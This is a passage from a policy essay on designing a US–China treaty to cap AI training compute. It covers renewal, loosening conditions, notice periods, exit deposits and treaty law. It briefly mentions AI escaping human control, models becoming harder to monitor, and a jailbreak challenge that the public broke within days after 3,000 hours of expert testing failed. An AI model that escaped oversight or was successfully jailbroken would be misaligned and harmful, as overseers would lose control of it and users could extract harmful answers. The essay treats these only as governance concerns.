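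An AI treaty that needed fresh ratification every two years could face this problem constantly. Kyoto's periods also had the weakness Harstad identifies, because a country that invested in clean energy could expect tougher demands in the next round.

The Paris Agreement replaced negotiated targets with national pledges, which countries renew every five years and are expected to strengthen each time. The pledges due in 2025 generally run to 2035, so investors get up to ten years' notice of government plans, more than they had under Kyoto. But a country can miss its own target without breaking the agreement. Deadlines have not worked well either. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reports that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted their new pledges by September 2025, seven months after the deadline.

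The Paris Agreement's withdrawal rules had a clearer effect. No country could give notice during the agreement's first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. His successor rejoined within four months. When Trump returned to office in 2025, the three-year bar had expired, so the second withdrawal took only a year.

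### Did the length make the difference?

The stated length of these treaties is a poor guide to how long their limits lasted. New START's limits had a fixed term and lasted 15 years, while Kyoto's had no end date and lasted 13. The ABM Treaty was meant to last indefinitely but ended after 30 years. The NPT began with a limited term and later became permanent. In most cases where limits ended, a major power had decided that they no longer served its interests.

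A treaty's length also reflects how hard the problem is. Governments could accept a permanent Montreal Protocol because they expected to manage without CFCs. Most members of the NPT had no plans to build a bomb, so an unlimited ban required little of them. Analysts who simply compared long treaties with short ones would credit length with success that owed more to easy conditions. Eight famous treaties are also too few and too different to separate the effect of length from that of easy conditions.

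The timing of events within a treaty is somewhat better evidence. Japan designed the Yamato as the naval limits neared their end, START's expiry interrupted inspections, and the Paris Agreement's waiting period kept the United States in for more than three years after it decided to leave. These episodes show that end dates and notice periods can change what governments do, but not which length would have been best.

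### Fast technology and slow treaties

Technological change caused the most trouble for the limits on warships and missiles. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers did not cap the warheads on each missile. Both sides went on to fit several warheads to one missile, which made their arsenals more destructive while staying within the launcher limit. Better algorithms could likewise make AI systems more capable while developers stayed within a cap on compute. The Washington treaty limited battleships just as aircraft were making them less important, although it also limited aircraft carriers.

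Even these technologies changed slowly compared with AI. The largest warships grew from about 18,000 tons in 1906 to about 41,000 tons in 1920, a little more than doubling in 14 years. AI training runs that grow fourfold a year would grow by the same factor in about seven months. The Washington treaty provided for a conference on new technology after eight years, which on that scale would correspond to a review after four months. The comparison is crude, since tonnage and the size of a training run measure different things, but it suggests that an AI treaty could not copy the review dates of older treaties.

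Warships and missile silos were also easier to count. They were large, took years to build and stayed in places that spies or satellites could watch. Their quality was harder to measure. Italy built cruisers well above the 10,000-ton limit, and foreign observers could count them but not tell exactly what they weighed. New START counted each heavy bomber as carrying one warhead, although it could carry many more, because a simple rule was easier to check than the true number.

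A treaty could count chips and data centres in much the same way as launchers, but not trained models. Under START, the United States cut up old bombers and left the pieces in the open so that Russian satellites could see them. A government that deleted a dangerous model would have no comparable way to prove that it had not kept a copy.

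## Writing the rules for renewal, loosening and exit

A treaty's end date can matter less than what happens if that date arrives without a new agreement. The limits may lapse, stay as they are or keep tightening, and governments will prepare for that outcome years ahead. Drafters have five main ways to let limits end or change, and many treaties combine several.

| Rule | If the parties agree on nothing new | What it encourages while the limits apply |
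|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | The limits end | Preparing to race as the date approaches |
| Renewal by vote | The limits end or continue, depending on what the vote is for | Winning over the states whose votes decide |
| Default terms | The old limits stay until the parties replace them | Finding ways to live with the limits |
| Relaxation condition | The limits stay until the parties meet the condition | Meeting the condition, or seeming to |
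| Withdrawal | The limits bind whoever remains | Preparing to leave, or threatening to |

Renewal by vote adds little when a treaty has only two members. In a treaty between the United States and China, either country could end the limits if continuing them required both countries' consent, or keep them in place if ending them did. The main choice is therefore whether the limits lapse or continue when the two disagree.

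### Conditions for loosening the limits

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, studies how limits might loosen. He imagines that China and the members of NATO have signed a cap on training compute while a weaker country stays outside. No signatory can switch off another's chips, so the main reason to comply is reputation. Once the parties meet a relaxation condition, the cap rises, and a large enough increase would in effect end the treaty.

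None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. He therefore proposes four tests for judging a condition:

- **Accuracy:** the parties can meet it only by dealing with the dangers, even if companies look for shortcuts.
- **Verifiability:** every party can tell when they have met it.
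- **Sovereignty:** governments keep a plausible way out if they change their minds about AI.
- **Precedent:** something similar has worked in an earlier treaty.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He then scores seven types of condition.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
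|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the conditions for later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

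A fixed time limit scores low on accuracy because the date arrives whether or not AI has become safer. Withdrawal scores low on verifiability because states can disagree about whether an event justified it, as they still do about North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A global project would let states balance safety against speed without competing, but any country whose participation was essential could keep the limits in force by staying out.

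Finke does not add up the scores. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, and the tests are weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1 in his order of importance, preparedness comes first with 23 points out of 30. The absence of incidents comes second with 21, although Finke calls it weak evidence. A few quiet years with today's systems are a poor guide to stronger ones, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents deliberately. The scores are probably too coarse to settle the choice.

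Preparedness is also the hardest condition to write down. Governments could ask a council of experts how likely catastrophe would be over, say, 25 years of unrestricted development, but they might reject the answer if they cared more than the council about unemployment and less about losing control of AI. A narrower condition could require a technical result, such as a mathematical proof that a system obeys its safety rules, or a defence against people who try to get harmful answers from it. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours in total without getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. A treaty that accepted this result would have loosened its limits too soon, because several people succeeded within five days when the developers opened the challenge to the public.

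The monitoring test OpenAI proposed for its first limit is also a preparedness condition. According to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, so each step might be harder to justify than the last. The company also disclosed that in September it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time so that it could work on safety and security, which set it back against competitors. A shared condition would have required its rivals to pause too.

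### Five years, then a decision

Finke leaves the conditions for relaxation to be settled later. States would cap training compute immediately and set up a new organisation, which would have five years to propose the conditions. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Any state could leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

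He takes the idea of doing research first from the 1985 ozone convention, but his limits would apply from the first day because AI moves much faster. The parties would make the final decision on the conditions because he expects some of them to worry about AI far more than others and wants to avoid terms that are too lax or too strict. If unanimity seemed unlikely, the treaty could name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough.

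The plan is weakest at the end of the fifth year, when the limits continue only if the parties agree on conditions or an extension. A government that wants to race can end the limits by rejecting both. The two-year extension would postpone the race but also give developers longer to prepare for it.

### Testing the four-month notice period

Finke derives the notice period from a scenario in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The signatories would need to be free of the treaty in time to stay ahead. He assumes the cap is about what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. The fastest planned gigawatt site would take 12 months to build, but the fastest frontier facility completed so far took around four, so he sets the notice period at four months.

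That leaves no slack in the worst case. If a signatory gave notice on the day construction began, it would be free of the agreement on the day the site opened. Any time the signatories spent noticing the site or arguing about it would keep them bound after it opened, although the outsider would still have to train its model.

Most sites take longer than four months to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt. It also notes that cooling equipment makes large sites hard to hide. Epoch AI's notes on construction speeds assume that a building typically needs 150 days after its roof is finished before it can operate, so that stage alone takes more than four months. Plans can also slip. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 to pass one gigawatt the following February, but a later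 Epoch AI list showed Meta's Prometheus as the largest site in late May and Colossus 2's next stage due in July. All of these build times come from American projects, and a country with less experience would probably be slower.

Construction times give useful warning only when the cap is close to the size of today's largest training runs. If the cap is as strict as the MIRI draft's, an outsider that already had 10,000 H100s could break it without building anything.

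A signatory that wanted to race could also use the clause. Four months is enough time for its rival to restart, which takes up to two months in Gan's slower cases, but it leaves little time to find hidden chips or persuade the government to stay. A 12-month period would allow more time for both, but a government convinced that an outsider was about to overtake it would not wait a year. Late in a pause, when a secret project could catch up within months, a frightened government might cheat rather than give notice. The agreement therefore needs separate clauses for an emergency caused by an outsider and for a state's decision to leave.

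### Who gains when talks fail

Harstad argues that it is better to keep the old limits in force while states negotiate new ones than to let them expire. The limits can still reflect new information, because the parties will change them whenever they both gain from it. States also keep investing, because a state that is comfortable under the old terms can hold out for better new ones.

The earlier example of two states splitting the gains from an agreement worth 10 shows the difference. Suppose A is better placed to race. If failed talks end all limits, A gets 4 from the race and B gets 1. An agreement adds 5, which they split evenly, so A gets 6.5 and B gets 3.5. If failed talks leave strict limits in place, each gets 3 without a new agreement and 5 with one.

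Suppose A can make one of two investments before the talks, each costing 0.8. One is the same data centre as before, which would raise A's result in a race by 1 and lower B's by 1, but would stand idle under the strict limits. The other is safe specialised systems, which would not help in a race but would raise both A's result under the old limits and the total value of a new agreement by 1.

| A's investment | Net gain to A if failed talks end the limits | Net gain to A if strict limits stay |
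|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Safe specialised systems | −0.3 | 0.2 |

A builds the data centre and neglects the safe systems when the limits lapse, and does the opposite when they stay. Finke's five-year term would therefore encourage the wrong investment in this example, even if the parties always reached a new agreement in the end.

Harstad draws on 1990s research on private contracts. In one simple version, the parties specify the quantity they expect to be best and renegotiate once they know more. To make up for the underinvestment described earlier, the default limits should be tighter than anyone expects to keep, and the parties would agree to loosen them at each negotiation. In Harstad's model this procedure can produce the best possible outcome, even though an observer might think governments kept backing down.

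The default in an AI treaty would need to be the automatically falling cap described earlier. Otherwise, a state that wanted weaker limits could gain by prolonging the talks.

Strict defaults can also give too much bargaining power to the state that loses least from them. If the old limits were worth 2 to A and 4 to B, B would get 6 of the 10. Even when limits were no longer needed, a government with little to lose from slower AI could refuse to loosen them until the other side offered something in return.

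### Terms that a state cannot leave

The advantage of strict default terms disappears if a state can leave the agreement. In the example, A gets 3 under the old limits but 4 in a race, so it could threaten to leave and demand 6.5 again. Harstad rules this out by assuming that countries comply. A government that foresaw being stuck with bad terms might also refuse to sign, and Finke warns that states are more likely to break treaties that leave them too little sovereignty.

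A longer notice period gives B time to prepare, which may make a race less attractive to A, but it does not remove the threat. Apart from that effect, A faces the same choice a year later, between 3 for staying and 4 for racing. Staying is worthwhile for A only if leaving reduces what it expects from the race by at least a quarter.

Scher and colleagues would make leaving far harder than that by requiring a departing state to give up its large chip clusters. They also suggest that states could place key AI infrastructure in third countries, where other states could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. These rules would protect the default terms, but the United States and China would probably accept them only if they were very frightened of AI. A state that had to give up its AI industry to leave might also stay and cheat instead.

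### What treaty law allows

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general law on leaving treaties. It has been in force since 27 January 1980 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980). China is a party. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law.

Under Article 54, states can end or leave a treaty as its text provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Even an AI treaty with no end date could therefore end quickly if every member wanted it to. The difficult case is when one state wants to leave and the others object.

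Under Article 56, if a treaty has no clause on ending or leaving it, a state has no right to withdraw unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies that right. A state that does have the right must give at least 12 months' notice, according to the text published by AALCO, an Asian and African legal organisation. Omitting an exit clause from an AI treaty would therefore make exit slower than under Finke's clause and make a dispute over its lawfulness more likely.

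Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. It applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state cannot rely on a change that it caused by breaking its own obligations. These conditions are very hard to meet. O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* cites a legal scholar who wrote in 2004 that no state had ever won a court case on this ground.

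Finke thinks that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories might meet the test. That seems doubtful, because the drafters would almost certainly have discussed outsiders, and the parties would then have foreseen the change. The same problem would arise if the compute needed for dangerous systems fell suddenly. Governments that want such events to release them from the limits should list those events in the treaty.

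### Leaving decisions for later

O'Keefe asks how people can make agreements that still work after advanced AI has changed the world. The parties may not know which future will occur, may be unable to list the possibilities, and may find the result unlike anything they know. He mainly proposes that they bind themselves now to decisions that someone will make later, under standards they agree on in advance. He describes five legal tools, mostly from private contracts.

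An option holds an offer open so that the other party can decide later. An AI treaty could give a state the right to a larger compute allowance once it had passed a safety test. Impossibility rules, the contract-law counterparts of Article 62, excuse a party when events destroy a basic assumption of the deal. O'Keefe cites an economic argument that the resulting loss should fall on whoever could most easily have prevented it or insured against it. Under an AI treaty, a state that failed to secure its models might therefore have to accept tighter limits if they were stolen.

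With a contractual standard, such as a duty to use best efforts, the parties don't have to list every case. Such a standard works only if a judge has something to measure conduct against. An American court upheld a promise to market books with due professional skill because the publishing industry had recognised practices. Another court refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their best efforts to agree on a renewal. A duty to develop AI with due caution would be more like the second promise, because the leading companies disagree about what caution requires.

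Renegotiation clauses have a similar weakness, because a duty to negotiate doesn't usually oblige the parties to agree. O'Keefe suggests that if one side's position has become much stronger, that side should have to pay heavily when talks fail. In the earlier example, a payment of 1.5 from A to B would leave each with 2.5 if talks failed, which restores the even split.

The remaining tool is to let a third party decide disputes. A technical expert can rule quickly, and courts overturn such rulings only on narrow grounds. Construction projects often have standing boards, typically of three experts, that settle disputes before they grow. Arbitration is more formal, and national courts enforce its rulings. No court could make the United States or China obey a ruling about AI, so a treaty panel would mainly settle the facts. The other state would then have to decide how to respond.

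### Settling shares early

Waiting for more information can also make a deal impossible. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. In its example, the United States and China have equal chances of dominating the future. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each government values every tenfold increase in resources equally, this gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an even split would give each 5,000.

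Both would accept an even split as long as neither had more than about a 92 percent chance of winning. Above that, the likely winner would want more than half. These figures depend on governments caring much less about each extra unit as they gain more. A leader who valued domination for its own sake might prefer the gamble.

Forethought also sees advantages in short deals, which limit the harm from misjudging the future. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years partly because its members did not know what the continent's resources were worth. But with a short deal, both sides may race for a stronger bargaining position before it expires. Forethought also worries that people will sign away too much before they understand the stakes. It suggests limits on how much anyone can commit, and ways to cancel deals that were clearly unwise when they were made.

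Forethought discusses deals that divide future wealth and power, but the reasoning also applies to compute. The two powers could agree on their relative shares of compute at the start, while each still fears losing, and set technical thresholds later, when they know more about the technology.

### A worked set of clauses

The following terms would suit a treaty between the United States and China that caps training compute. The treaty has no end date. If the two governments cannot agree on changes, the limits stay in force and the cap keeps falling.

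| Clause | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cap at signature | 10^26 operations | A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need nearly four months to reach it |
| Automatic tightening | Tenfold a year | This offsets the best guess for algorithmic progress |
| Technical body's discretion | Twofold to 50-fold a year | This is the 80 percent range for that estimate |
| Lowest cap for now | 10^25 operations, until inspectors can find sites with 1,000 H100s | Such a site would need nearly four months to reach it |
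| Growth in each state's chips | At most 1.4-fold a year | A five-year pause between equals failed once compute grew by about 1.5-fold a year |
| Reviews | At month 18, then every two years | Gan's main example stops holding at month 18.9; two years suits a cap that adjusts itself |
| Deadline for relaxation conditions | Two years | The Montreal Protocol followed the ozone convention after two years |
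| Each loosening | At most threefold, six months apart | This allows about three months to train a system at the new limit and three to test it |
| Disputes panel | Three members | Each state picks one, and the third prevents a tie |
| Outsider emergency | 30 days for a ruling and 60 to restart | A new site typically needs 150 days after its roof is finished, which leaves 60 to spare |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice | This matches Article 56 and gives the other state time to prepare |
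| Exit deposit | One-third of each state's frontier chips, held in third countries | Leaving stops being worthwhile at a quarter in the bargaining example, and a third adds a margin |

The two governments would have to approve the conditions for loosening the limits, but the panel alone would decide whether developers had met them, so neither government could block a loosening it had already accepted in principle. Two loosenings a year would roughly cancel the automatic tightening, so AI could improve about as fast as its algorithms did. In an outsider emergency, both states could carry out training runs up to the size of the outsider's largest. During a withdrawal, the departing state would stay under inspection for the full year, and the other could prepare its chips during the last two months, so that neither had a head start.

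Some of these numbers are fragile. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s could reach the first cap in 12 days, and inspectors cannot yet rule out sites of that size, so the treaty would also depend on keeping track of chips. The limit on chip growth would protect a five-year pause only if algorithms did not improve, which is one reason for holding a review after 18 months. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the cap would reach its lowest permitted level after a year and then start to loosen unless inspectors had learned to find smaller sites.

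It would be hard to persuade Washington and Beijing to accept the exit deposit, because a third country could seize the chips in a crisis. Governments could replace it with a large payment held in escrow, but a state that expected to win a race might think leaving was worth the money. Equal growth limits would preserve America's large lead in computing power, so China would probably ask for a faster rate until it caught up. Forethought's reasoning implies that the two governments should settle the rate before they sign.
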